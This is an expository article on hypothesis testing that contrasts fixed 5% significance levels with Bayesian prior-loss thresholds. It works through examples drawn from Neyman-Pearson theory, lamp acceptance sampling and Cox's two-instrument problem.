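# Fixed significance levels and Bayesian thresholds in hypothesis testing

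## How a test is built and where the significance level enters

A statistical hypothesis test is a rule for using data to decide whether to reject a hypothesis about how those data arose. Drug regulators use such rules to judge whether a treatment works, and factories use them to decide whether a batch is fit to ship. The best-known theory of testing comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who began working on it together in 1926. The user first fixes the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, very often at 5%, and then looks for the rule that minimizes the probability of failing to reject it when it is false. Critics call the 5% arbitrary. Bayesian statisticians, who assign probabilities to the hypotheses themselves, would set a cut-off for each problem based on how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand and how serious each mistake would be. In the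 simplest problems, the two approaches produce tests of the same form and differ only in the cut-off.

### Two hypotheses, two errors

The hypothesis that a test may reject is called the null hypothesis, or H0, and the competing hypothesis is called the alternative, or H1. Either can be simple or composite. A simple hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible result. "This coin lands heads half the time" is simple because it determines, for example, the chance of seven heads in ten tosses. "This coin favours heads" is composite because it covers a range of coins, each with its own probabilities. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) illustrates the distinction with the normal distribution, or bell curve. A hypothesis that specifies both the mean and the spread is simple, while one that specifies only the mean is composite.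 The unknown spread is then a nuisance parameter, a quantity that affects the data but is not being tested.

A test can go wrong in two ways.

| | H0 is true | H1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Test rejects H0 | type I error, probability α | correct, probability 1 − β |
| Test does not reject H0 | correct, probability 1 − α | type II error, probability β |

The significance level, α, is the highest probability of a type I error that the test allows. The power of the test, 1 − β, is the probability that it rejects H0 when H0 is false. Older texts, and some newer ones, write β for the power itself. Neither α nor β is the probability that a hypothesis is true. An α of 5% means that the test rejects H0 in at most one in twenty cases where H0 is true. The share of rejected hypotheses that were in fact true also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true.

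Deciding which error to call type I already involves a judgement about which matters more. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, quote Neyman's advice that the type I error should be the one the statistician thinks it more important to avoid, a choice he called subjective. So someone has weighed the two errors, at least roughly, before anyone chooses α. In a 1950 passage that Kubiak, Kawalec and Kiersztyn (2021) reproduce in *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks*, Neyman wrote that the two errors differ in importance "with rare exceptions", and that the choice of test has to reflect this.

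### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Suppose a doctor must decide whether a patient has a disease, an example from MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015), a set of lecture notes. H0 is that the patient is healthy, H1 that the patient is ill. Let a blood test return one of five grades, with these invented probabilities:

| Grade | Probability if healthy (H0) | Probability if ill (H1) | Likelihood ratio |
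|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under H1 divided by its probability under H0. For continuous measurements, densities replace probabilities. A grade of 5 is twenty times as probable in an ill patient as in a healthy one.

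Each test here is defined by the list of grades on which the doctor will reject H0. Neyman and Pearson called this list the critical region. Adding a grade to the list raises α by the grade's "healthy" probability and lowers β by its "ill" probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore the power gained per unit of α, so when α is limited, it is sensible to add the grades with the highest ratios first. For example, rejecting on grades 5, 4, 3 and 2 gives a power of 0.90, while rejecting on grade 1 alone gives a power of 0.10, even though α is 0.50 in both cases.

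The Neyman-Pearson lemma generalizes this. If a test of two simple hypotheses rejects H0 whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a positive threshold k, then no other test with an equal or smaller α has a smaller β.

To prove this, let R be the set of results with a ratio above k, and let S be the critical region of a rival test with the same α. R and S have the same total probability under H0, so what remains of each after removing the results they share also has equal probability under H0. Every result left in R has a ratio above k, while every result left in S lies outside R and so has a ratio of k or less. Under H1, the remainder of R therefore has at least k times that shared H0 probability, and the remainder of S has at most k times it. Adding the common results back raises both probabilities by the same amount, so R has at least as much power as S. A rival with a smaller α does no better,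 because its remainder has a smaller probability under H0. Neyman and Pearson gave essentially this argument in 1933, with the ratio inverted.

With discrete data, there may be no test at exactly the chosen significance level. No list of grades in the table has an α of exactly 3%, and the doctor could reach that figure only by letting a random draw decide on some of the results. The MIT notes make the same point about the conventional 5% level.

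### Choosing the threshold

The lemma holds for every k, so it yields a family of best tests. In the example, rejecting on grade 5 alone gives α = 0.01 and β = 0.80. Adding grade 4 gives 0.05 and 0.50, adding grade 3 gives 0.20 and 0.25, and adding grade 2 gives 0.50 and 0.10. Each of these is the best test at its own level, and a doctor who wants less of one error must accept more of the other. E. L. Lehmann, a Berkeley statistician who did much to systematise the theory, plotted this trade-off in a 1958 paper. With α on one axis and β on the other, the best tests lie on a curve that bends towards the origin, from the point where the test never rejects to the point where it always does. The lemma rules out everything above the curve but doesn't determine which point on it to choose.

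The usual way to choose a point is to fix α and solve for k, the threshold that the likelihood ratio exceeds with probability α when H0 is true. This threshold then determines β. With α at 5%, the doctor rejects on grades 5 and 4 and misses half the patients who are ill. The calculation does not account for whether missing half of them is tolerable.

In *Significance Level and Power* (1958), Lehmann thought this neglected too much and suggested linking the two errors by a rule such as β = 9α. Under that rule, an α of 1% goes with a power of 91%, and an α of 5% with a power of only 55%. Lecture notes from Duke University mention the special case in which k makes the two error probabilities equal. Minimizing the larger of the two expected losses, α times the loss from a type I error and β times the loss from a type II error, also leads to a rule of this kind. Lehmann called his proposal only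 a more reasonable rule of thumb than a fixed α. He wrote that no rule is both logically convincing and right for all occasions "except the Bayes solution", and that this solution qualifies only if the user knows enough about the losses and the prior probabilities.

The Bayes solution needs four numbers. The prior probabilities π0 and π1 are the probabilities of H0 and H1 before the data come in, and they sum to 1. For the doctor, π1 could be the share of similar patients who have the disease. The losses are L0, the cost of rejecting a true H0, and L1, the cost of failing to reject a false one. A healthy patient whom the doctor treats as ill faces needless further tests, and an ill patient whom the doctor sends home may get worse. The expected loss of a test is then

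π0L0α + π1L1β.

Finding the test that minimises this sum sounds like a search over all possible tests, but the problem falls apart into one small decision per result. Write f0(x) and f1(x) for the probabilities of result x under the two hypotheses. Since α is the sum of f0(x) over the results on which the test rejects, and β is the sum of f1(x) over all the others, every result adds exactly one term to the expected loss. If the test rejects on x, the term is π0L0f0(x). If it does not, the term is π1L1f1(x). The total is smallest when each result contributes the smaller of its two terms, so the test should reject on x whenever

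π1L1f1(x) > π0L0f0(x), which is to say f1(x)/f0(x) > π0L0/(π1L1).

When the two terms are equal, either decision will do. As in the lemma, the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, which is now the prior-loss ratio, k = π0L0/(π1L1). The MIT notes derive the same formula by starting from an observed result. They use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the two hypotheses, then choose the decision with the smaller expected loss. The two methods agree because updating divides both terms by the same quantity, so the larger term stays larger.

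The priors and losses enter only as the products π0L0 and π1L1. A rare disease that is terrible to miss can therefore call for the same test as a common one that is merely unpleasant to miss. Two doctors who disagree about both how common the disease is and how bad a missed case would be may end up with the same k, so nobody can tell from the threshold alone which part of it came from belief and which from values.

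For two simple hypotheses, a Bayesian test is one of the best tests in the Neyman-Pearson family, and a best test at a fixed level is a Bayesian test for some prior-loss ratio. The doctor's 5% test minimises expected loss for any ratio between 1.67 and 7.5. If one patient in ten is ill and a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 1, and the doctor should reject on grade 3 as well, at a significance level of 20%. Whether 5% is a good level depends on the ratio, which someone who picks 5% out of habit has not considered.

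### What Neyman and Pearson said about the balance

In the first 1933 paper, Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence about the truth of a particular hypothesis. They proposed to look for rules "to govern our behaviour" that would keep the user from being wrong too often in the long run. To discuss how often is too often, they recalled Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends, they wrote, on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger that released criminals pose to the community, and on current ethical views about punishment. They could show mathematically how to control and minimise the two risks, but they held that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator" and did not present 5% as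 a law.

Everything on that list bears on the losses. The share of defendants who are guilty, which would be the prior, does not appear.

The habit of using 5% owes more to the statistician R. A. Fisher, whose 1925 handbook made significance testing popular across the sciences. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, traces the habit partly to the layout of Fisher's tables, which gave cut-offs for a few levels such as 5% and 1% and so suited users who had chosen a level beforehand. In 1978 Pearson wrote to Neyman that without those tables they would not have thought so readily of controlling the first kind of error. Neyman and Pearson used 5% and 1% in their worked examples but recommended no standard level. Lehmann was therefore surprised that Fisher later attacked them for fixing one, objecting that no scientist keeps to the same level from year to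 year and in all circumstances.

Fisher used the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if H0 is true. Hubbard and Bayarri stress that a p-value is calculated from the data and that Fisher read it as evidence against H0 in a single experiment, whereas α is a long-run error rate that the user sets before seeing any data. Rejecting H0 whenever p is no greater than α is a valid way to run a Neyman-Pearson test, but a 5% test that yields a p-value of 0.001 still has an error rate of 5%, not 0.1%.

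In their second paper of 1933, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, Neyman and Pearson asked which statements useful to the statistician hold whatever the prior probabilities are. For simple hypotheses, statements about α and β do, because each is a probability calculated assuming that one particular hypothesis is true, but the expected loss depends on the priors. Lehmann quotes a line from the same paper about adjusting the balance between the two risks "to meet the type of problem before us". Neyman and Pearson had also remarked in the first paper that where a single critical region is best against every alternative, even exact knowledge of the alternatives' prior probabilities could not improve the test. That is correct once α is fixed, but it leaves open whether the choice of α should have depended on the prior probability of H0.

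Nearly thirty years later, Pearson explained in *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference* (1962) that he and Neyman had left a gap in their mathematics for personal judgement, including the choice of significance level. They knew that inferences must use prior information and that decisions must take account of costs, but had concluded that one could very rarely put sure numbers on either. They had already said in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (Neyman and Pearson, 1928) that tests give no final verdict and that an investigator can seldom express all the relevant reasons in figures.

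Pearson illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle from the Bayesian L. J. Savage. King Hiero suspects his goldsmiths of adulterating a crown, and Archimedes weighs it in air and in water to compare its density with that of pure gold. If the king will hang the goldsmiths only when the odds on their guilt reach 10 to 1, then with four weighings one plausible set of prior opinions corresponds to a significance level of 1.5%, and another to 0.07%. Pearson found such calculations illuminating, but they also gave him doubts because the results depended so much on opinions the king could not vouch for. The king in his story prefers to order 25 weighings, with a cut-off that keeps the risk of hanging innocent men and the risk of letting off men who have adulterated the crown to a stated degree at about 1% each. He admits that these figures are somewhat arbitrary too, but he understands them. His answer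 is reasonable if he can order more weighings. With only four, he could reduce one risk only by increasing the other, as on Lehmann's curve.

Pearson's point about sure numbers has exceptions, and he and Neyman knew of one from the start. In a footnote to the second 1933 paper, they mention sampling inspection in mass production, where firms routinely run tests and a wrong conclusion wastes effort or money.

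## Accepting or withholding a batch of lamps

A lamp manufacturer tests a sample from each batch and then either puts the batch on the market or withholds it. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, takes this example from a 1936 paper by Neyman and Pearson and from Abraham Wald, who in 1950 set out a general theory of statistical decisions. Exactly 4% of the lamps are defective under H0, and exactly 10% under H1. Birnbaum suggests that a manufacturer might pick these figures because a batch with 4% or fewer is definitely good and one with 10% or more is definitely bad. The example leaves out batches in between, such as one with 7%. Rejecting H0 means withholding the batch, so a type I error is withholding a good batch and a type II error is shipping a bad one.

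Birnbaum chose lamps because the manufacturer is deciding what to do, whereas a scientist who rejects a hypothesis is usually deciding that something is true. This makes the example the strongest case for including losses in the theory of testing. Neyman and Pearson discussed a similar case in a 1933 footnote. They wrote that if accepted samples are going to be used and rejected ones discarded, other ideas of relative value may come in, but the problem is then no longer simply one of telling hypotheses apart.

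### Three rules for 25 lamps

The manufacturer tests 25 lamps and counts the defective ones. In a large batch, removing 25 lamps hardly changes the rest, so if a fraction p of the batch is defective, the chance of finding exactly d defectives is

C(25, d) pᵈ(1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵈ,

where C(25, d) is the number of ways to pick d lamps out of 25. That number cancels in the likelihood ratio. Each defective lamp multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.04, or 2.5, and each sound lamp multiplies it by 0.90/0.96, or 0.9375. One more defective among the 25 therefore raises the ratio by a factor of 8/3. Since the ratio always rises with the count, the best tests are the obvious ones, in which the manufacturer withholds the batch once the count reaches some cut-off.

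| Withhold the batch at | α (good batches withheld) | β (bad batches shipped) | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more defectives | 0.264 | 0.271 | 1.4 |
| 3 or more | 0.076 | 0.537 | 3.8 |
| 4 or more | 0.017 | 0.764 | 10.1 |

Birnbaum's own illustration is the cut-off of 3, at which the manufacturer ships the batch if the sample contains fewer than three defectives.

Suppose that the manufacturer will not accept an α above 5%. This ceiling is realistic, since inspection standards often combine an "acceptable quality level" with a 5% risk of rejecting batches of that quality, according to Kiermeier's manual on acceptance sampling. The cut-off of 3 has an α of 7.6%, which is too high, so the manufacturer has to wait for a fourth defective and ships about three-quarters of the bad batches. If half of all batches are bad, 44% of those that reach the market are bad,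 only slightly less than the 50% that would be bad if the manufacturer shipped everything.

Part of the damage comes from the jump in α between 7.6% and 1.7%, and the manufacturer could reduce it by randomizing. If it always withheld at 4 or more, and withheld at exactly 3 with a probability of 56%, α would be exactly 5%, but it would still ship 64% of bad batches. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, observes that practitioners very rarely use such tests, since an experimenter doesn't want the decision to depend on a random number unrelated to the experiment.

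### The ratio behind each rule

If good and bad batches are equally common and the two errors equally serious, the prior-loss ratio is 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.53 at one defective lamp and 1.42 at two, so the manufacturer should withhold a batch with two or more defectives. Average losses lead to the same cut-off. If each error counts as a loss of one unit, the average loss per batch is 0.268 for a cut-off of 2, 0.307 for a cut-off of 3 and 0.390 for a cut-off of 4. The 5% ceiling requires a cut-off of 4, which makes the average loss nearly 50% higher than the minimum.

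As with the doctor's blood test, we can also work backwards from a cut-off to the prior-loss ratios for which it is best. These lie between the likelihood ratio at the count just below the cut-off and the likelihood ratio at the cut-off.

| Withhold at | Best when the prior-loss ratio is between |
|---|---|
| 1 or more defectives | 0.20 and 0.53 |
| 2 or more | 0.53 and 1.42 |
| 3 or more | 1.42 and 3.78 |
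| 4 or more | 3.78 and 10.07 |

Below 0.20, the manufacturer should withhold every batch, whatever the sample shows. Dudley likewise works backwards from a test to the ratios for which it is best. In an example with only three possible results, a single test is best for every ratio from 0.04 to 6.6, so the range can be very wide when the data are coarse.

Where might a manufacturer's ratio come from? Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, uses a "break-even quality", the fraction defective at which accepting and rejecting a batch cost the same. In the simplest case, it equals the cost of rejecting one item divided by the cost of accepting one defective item. Take a batch of 1,000 lamps, ignoring the few already tested. If the manufacturer withholds it, workers sort it lamp by lamp at 7 cents each, and every defective lamp that reaches a customer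 costs a dollar. The break-even quality is then 7%. Sorting a good batch costs 70 dollars and catches 40 defectives, a loss of 30 dollars. Shipping a bad batch costs 100 dollars when sorting would have cost 70, which is also a loss of 30 dollars. Changing the price of sorting changes the balance:

| Share of good batches | Sorting cost per lamp (cents) | L0 (dollars) | L1 (dollars) | Prior-loss ratio | Withhold at |
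|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 7 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 2 or more |
| One half | 9 | 50 | 10 | 5.0 | 4 or more |
| Nine in ten | 7 | 30 | 30 | 9.0 | 4 or more |
| Nine in ten | 5 | 10 | 50 | 1.8 | 3 or more |
| Nine in ten | 4.5 | 5 | 55 | 0.8 | 2 or more |

The 5% rule is right when sorting is expensive or when bad batches are rare enough that a few defectives in a sample are probably due to chance. But a 2-cent change in the price of sorting is enough to change the best cut-off, and the 5% calculation doesn't include any prices.

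In the third row, where nine batches in ten are good and sorting costs 7 cents, a manufacturer who ships everything untested loses an average of 3 dollars per batch. The best rule for 25 lamps reduces that loss to 2.74 dollars, a saving of 26 cents. Testing the sample costs 1.75 dollars, or 60 cents after allowing for the defectives it catches, so at these prices the manufacturer does better not to test. Hald similarly finds, in general terms, that accepting small batches without inspection may minimize average cost.

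### The charge of arbitrariness

The tables make the complaint that 5% is arbitrary more precise. Anyone who fixes α acts as if some prior-loss ratio were correct, without having examined that ratio. A manufacturer who tests 25 lamps with α capped at 5% makes the same decision on every batch as one who studied the factory's records and costs and settled on a ratio between 3.78 and 10.07.

The words "as if" matter because the manufacturer may have no opinion about how many batches are bad, so the critic cannot accuse anyone of a false belief. The objection also does not affect the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which leaves the choice among best tests open. Birnbaum, who defended error probabilities as a guide to interpreting research data, agreed that the theory does not determine that choice, and wrote that people always make it "implicitly if not explicitly".

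Critics want the manufacturer to minimize expected loss instead and to state the weights on α and β openly. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), a review of such methods, traces the proposal to Savage and another Bayesian, Dennis Lindley. Morris DeGroot thought it "more reasonable" than fixing α and minimizing β, and José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called it the only coherent approach. For lamps, the proposal is hard to fault if the weights are available, and replies to the critics mostly concern cases where they are not.

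### What defenders reply

A manufacturer may know which error is worse without being able to quantify the harm of either. It can then follow Neyman's advice and treat the worse error as type I. Knowing which error is worse is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it is far from enough to justify a 5% level. With equal priors, the cut-off of 4 is best only if withholding a good batch is at least 3.8 times as bad as shipping a bad one.

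For lamps, the opposite ranking is just as plausible, because a withheld batch isn't lost. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page from a handbook of engineering statistics, calculates how much inspection is needed when a factory tests every item in a rejected batch and replaces the defective ones. A false alarm then means some extra testing, while a bad batch on the market leads to complaints and returns. A manufacturer who sees it this way should cap β. The inspection engineers Harold Dodge and Harry Romig did so in 1929, when they published plans that limited the chance of accepting a batch of a stated bad quality to 10%. With a sample of 25 lamps, that cap means withholding the batch if even one is defective. The manufacturer then ships only 7% of bad batches but withholds 64% of good ones. A 5% cap would be unworkable, because 7.2% of samples from bad batches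 contain no defectives, so even shipping only when the sample has none would exceed the cap. Knowing which error is worse determines which one to cap but not where to set the cap, and here that choice can put the cut-off anywhere from one defective to four.

Another reply is that there may be no agreed priors or costs to put into the formula. Neyman and Pearson argued in 1928 that someone who lacks a prior and assumes one, for instance by treating all hypotheses as equally probable, makes an assumption that is itself "arbitrary" and gets results of doubtful value. The difficulty with costs is familiar in classification, where a rule sorts cases into categories and the designer often caps the rate of the worse mistake. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) describes the costs of misclassification as often "difficult to quantify". *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification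 for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) states that practitioners can find costs harder to choose and interpret than an upper limit on an error rate.

This argument has some force, because an α of 1.7% holds whatever share of batches is bad, so a manufacturer and a suspicious buyer can agree on it even if they disagree about the state of the factory. But an upper limit that is easy to understand can still be a bad one, so the argument doesn't show that the cap should be 5%. The premise is also often false in a factory. Hald thought it reasonable to assume that producers know from past data how batch quality varies in normal running, and that they know what inspection and rejection cost. When one department inspects parts for another, it will normally also know the cost of letting a defective part through. Hald therefore objected to choosing the two risks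 by convention. He concluded that the hypothesis-testing approach "should only be used as a last resort", and that even then both risks should depend on the size of the batch and on the costs. A statistics textbook from Macmillan makes a similar distinction, reporting that weighing the consequences has won favour where people can easily express them in money, while scientific researchers have been reluctant to take it up.

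Rough figures are often enough. Suppose the manufacturer can say only that between 80% and 90% of batches are good, and that shipping a bad batch costs four to six times as much as withholding a good one. The prior-loss ratio then lies between 0.67 and 2.25. The manufacturer can't tell whether to withhold at two defectives or at three, but can rule out four, and therefore the 5% rule. Hald found that complete inspection plans also tolerate rough assumptions. Dodge and Romig had assumed that all normal batches come from a process of constant quality. In an example where quality varied, their plans still had at least 94% of the best achievable efficiency for batches of 100 to 2,000 items, if 10% defective counts as bad. Hald thought that choosing the right kind of model mattered more than knowing its parameters precisely.

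Yet Hald himself kept one fixed limit, a cap on the chance of accepting a really bad batch. His reason is probably the best defence of such limits in this setting. Sooner or later a manufacturing process goes wrong and turns out poor batches until someone notices. Records of normal running leave these batches out. A manufacturer who relied on the records alone might stop inspecting, as in the 7-cent example above, and would then have no protection when the machine failed. The cap provides that protection without an estimate of how often machines fail. It is a cap on β, though, and Hald admitted that its size was "to a large extent" arbitrary.

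The remaining reply, which Pearson gave to his King Hiero, is to collect more data. In a plan given by NIST, the inspector tests 52 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. Its α is about 0.15 when 4% of the batch is defective, and its β is about 0.22 when 10% is defective. Both are lower than for 25 lamps with a cut-off of 2. The manufacturer can also choose tolerable values of α and β and solve two equations for the sample size and cut-off. There is no direct formula for the solution, but a computer can find an approximate one by trial. Getting both error rates below 5% takes about 190 lamps.

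This is good advice whenever lamps are cheap to test, and it addresses the worst flaw in the 25-lamp example, where nobody had checked β. But it works only if the manufacturer does check β. A manufacturer who increases the sample from 25 lamps to 52 and keeps the 5% ceiling on α can withhold a batch only if the sample has at least six defectives, because a cut-off of five gives an α of 5.6%. The new rule still accepts 58% of bad batches and leaves most of the extra information unused.

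Testing also costs money, so the right sample size depends on how much protection against error is worth buying. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* simulates a problem in which each error costs 100 and each observation 1.25. If the user chooses both the cut-off and the number of observations to minimize expected loss, the Neyman-Pearson test becomes a Bayesian rule with a sample size fixed in advance. When the prior probability of H0 was as high as 0.86 or 0.9, no sample was worth its cost, so the best choice was to decide without data.

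The lecture takes its problem from a US Navy captain who, during the Second World War, doubted the fixed-sample rule that the Navy had told him to use when comparing two designs of an ordnance device. Wald proposed letting the data determine when to stop. In the lamp example, the inspector tests one lamp at a time, multiplying the likelihood ratio by 2.5 for each defective lamp and by 0.9375 for each sound one. The inspector withholds the batch if the ratio rises above an upper limit and ships it if the ratio falls below a lower one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The manufacturer can therefore keep the same error probabilities while testing fewer lamps on average, but still has to choose the two limits.

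## One 5% level for a precise and an imprecise instrument

The lamp manufacturer runs the same test on every batch, so anyone who knows the prices can calculate the cost of a badly chosen level. If a laboratory's instruments differ in precision, testing at 5% on all of them can also produce more errors of both types than necessary. Showing this requires no prior probabilities or prices.

### Cox's two instruments

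The standard example comes from David Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), where he used it for a different purpose. A scientist wants to learn the mean, θ, of a normal population from a single observation. A random device, such as a fair coin, decides whether the observation comes from a population with a large standard deviation, σ1, or from one with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation, σ2. The scientist knows both standard deviations and which population supplied the observation. Later writers usually describe the two populations as two measuring instruments. H0 is that θ is zero, and H1 is that θ has a particular positive value, θ′, about as large as σ1.

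The scientist wants a 5% level and as much power as possible. Cox compared two tests.

| Test | Imprecise instrument: reject H0 above | Precise instrument: reject H0 above |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1.64σ1 | 1.64σ2 |
| Most powerful overall | about 1.28σ1 | about 5σ2 |

The conditional test has an α of 5% on whichever instrument the scientist used. The other test comes from applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the whole experiment, including the coin toss, and its α is 5% only on average. Cox's figures fit a second instrument about ten times as precise as the first. On that instrument, θ′ lies ten standard deviations from zero, and a cut-off halfway between them almost never leads to an error of either type. The scientist can therefore let α rise to nearly 10% on the imprecise instrument. This raises power there from 26% to 39%, and average power over the two instruments from 63% to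 69%.

Cox accepted the more powerful test for someone who only wants a rule with certain long-run properties, although he doubted that those properties were sensible to want. For someone who wants to learn from the data in hand, he thought the test "surely no good". If the imprecise instrument gives a reading of 1.4σ1, the scientist rejects H0 only because the coin might have landed the other way, even though the coin has nothing to do with θ. If the random device instead picked the precise instrument nine times in ten, the same calculation would allow an α of 50% on the imprecise one, and the scientist would reject H0 on any positive reading from it.

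Cox concluded that error probabilities should refer, as far as possible, to observations that match the actual one in every respect that carries no information about the parameter. Fisher called such a feature an ancillary statistic. The choice of instrument is an ancillary statistic, and the values of the explanatory variable in an ordinary regression are too, if they were drawn at random from a known distribution.

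Lehmann discussed a version of the example in 1993, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. He preferred the more powerful test for acceptance sampling, where the manufacturer cares about the long-run frequency of errors, and the conditional test for science, where only the circumstances at hand matter. In his view, the user has to decide which repetitions of the experiment are relevant before "level" and "power" mean anything. He knew of no general principle for making this choice and called that a fundamental gap in the theory.

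This dispute is about where to calculate the error probabilities. It does not explain why α should be 5% for both instruments once the scientist has agreed to calculate it separately for each. Cox took the use of 5% for both from what he called "the conventional formulation", which he accepted for the sake of the example.

### What a constant level wastes

In a less extreme pair of instruments, the two hypotheses are 1 standard error apart on one and 4 standard errors apart on the other. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, which for a single reading is the standard deviation of the instrument's readings. Two studies could replace the two instruments if one had 16 times as many observations as the other, because its average would be four times as precise.

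Let z be the reading in standard errors and d the distance between the hypotheses. A test that rejects H0 when z exceeds a cut-off c has

α = 1 − Φ(c) and β = Φ(c − d),

where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below c. The likelihood ratio is exp(dz − d²/2), so a threshold of k corresponds to the cut-off

c = (log k)/d + d/2,

with natural logarithms. A 5% level puts the cut-off at 1.645 on both instruments. A common threshold with log k = 0.95, or k of about 2.6, puts it at 1.45 on the imprecise instrument and 2.24 on the precise one.

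| Rule | α and β, imprecise | α and β, precise | Average α and β | k, imprecise and precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 5% on each | 0.050, 0.740 | 0.050, 0.009 | 0.050, 0.375 | 3.1, 0.24 |
| Common threshold | 0.074, 0.674 | 0.013, 0.039 | 0.043, 0.356 | 2.6, 2.6 |
| β = 9α on each | 0.075, 0.671 | 0.007, 0.062 | 0.041, 0.367 | 2.6, 6.4 |

The common threshold produces fewer errors of both kinds than the constant level. If a laboratory uses each instrument for half of its tests, then in every thousand tests of a true H0 it wrongly rejects 43 instead of 50, and in every thousand tests of a false H0 it fails to reject 356 instead of 375. Any common threshold k between about 2.4 and 2.8 lowers both average error rates. Near the bottom of that range, the average α is just under 5% and the average β is 0.34.

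The last column of the table explains the waste, since the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is the power gained per unit of α. With α at 5% on each instrument, adding 0.001 to α on the imprecise instrument raises its power by about 0.003, while taking 0.001 from α on the precise one lowers its power by only about 0.0002. The laboratory should therefore tighten the precise test and loosen the imprecise one, and it can keep gaining power until the likelihood ratios at the two cut-offs are equal.

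Once the two tests have the same threshold, neither average error rate can be lowered without raising the other. As in the Bayes solution, a test with threshold k minimises kα + β, so two tests with the same k together minimise k times the sum of the αs plus the sum of the βs. Another pair of tests with a lower average α and no higher average β, or the reverse, would make that total smaller, which is impossible. The lemma gives the same answer when applied to the instrument and the reading together, since the coin's probability of one half cancels out of the likelihood ratio. If the thresholds differ and readings vary continuously, one average error rate can always be lowered without raising the other. With counts of defective lamps, each test was best for a whole range of k, so two 5% tests may have a value of k in common.

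The 5% test also gives strange results on the precise instrument. A reading of 1.645 standard errors is much closer to zero than to θ′ and four times as probable under H0 as under H1, yet the scientist rejects H0 for any reading above it. In Cox's own example, a reading of 2σ2 is about ten trillion times as probable under H0, and the conditional 5% test still rejects H0. Rejecting H0 in these cases might be acceptable to someone who only wants to know whether the data are consistent with H0 and doesn't take θ′ seriously as the alternative, but it makes little sense as a choice between the two hypotheses.

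The usual reason for fixing α is that a type I error is more serious than a type II error. In 1958, Lehmann pointed out that a fixed α conflicts with this reason when the data are very informative, because β is then much smaller than α. With the precise instrument here, a type I error is more than five times as probable as a type II error. Lehmann's rule of thumb, β = 9α, which he proposed to apply to conditional error probabilities, gives a lower average α and a lower average β than the constant level. It can still be improved slightly, because its thresholds differ between the instruments. A common threshold with the same average α of 0.041 lowers the average β from 0.367 to 0.362.

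The most powerful overall test uses a common threshold k for both instruments, and the scientist sets k so that α averages 5% over the two. Cox objected that the cut-off on the imprecise instrument then depends on how often chance picks the precise one. A common threshold avoids this problem if the scientist sets k beforehand, for instance from the prior-loss ratio. The cut-off on the imprecise instrument is then the same whether or not a better instrument exists. Cox remarked that methods based only on the observed likelihood ratio avoid the problem, since the ratio is the same whether or not one conditions on the instrument used.

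### The same waste as a losing bet

Statisticians had long known that testing every hypothesis at one level, whatever the distribution of the data, conflicts with maximising expected utility. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) connect this conflict with the "Dutch Book" argument of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti imagined a bookmaker who names a price for a bet on each of several events. If the prices break the rules of probability, a gambler can choose a combination of bets, each acceptable to the bookmaker, on which the bookmaker loses money whatever happens. Such prices are called incoherent, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove that testing at a constant level is incoherent too.

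To turn preferences between tests into bets, they assume that a scientist who prefers one test to another is willing to bear the first test's expected loss instead of the second's. The scientist then accepts the difference between the two expected losses as a gamble. Suppose that every error carries a loss of one unit and that the scientist prefers the 5% test to the common-threshold test on each instrument. Those two preferences produce the following gains and losses, with totals calculated before rounding.

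| Preferring the 5% test on | If H0 is true | If H1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| the imprecise instrument | +0.024 | −0.067 |
| the precise instrument | −0.037 | +0.030 |
| both | −0.014 | −0.037 |

Either preference could be reasonable alone, but someone who holds both loses whichever hypothesis is true. The first gamble amounts to buying a ticket for 0.74 units that pays one unit if H0 is true, and the second to selling the same ticket for 0.44. The implied beliefs are even further apart than these prices. With equal losses, the 5% test is best on the imprecise instrument for someone who gives H0 a prior probability of 0.76, and on the precise instrument for someone who gives it 0.19. A scientist who tests one hypothesis at 5% on both instruments therefore acts as if its prior probability changed greatly with the instrument.

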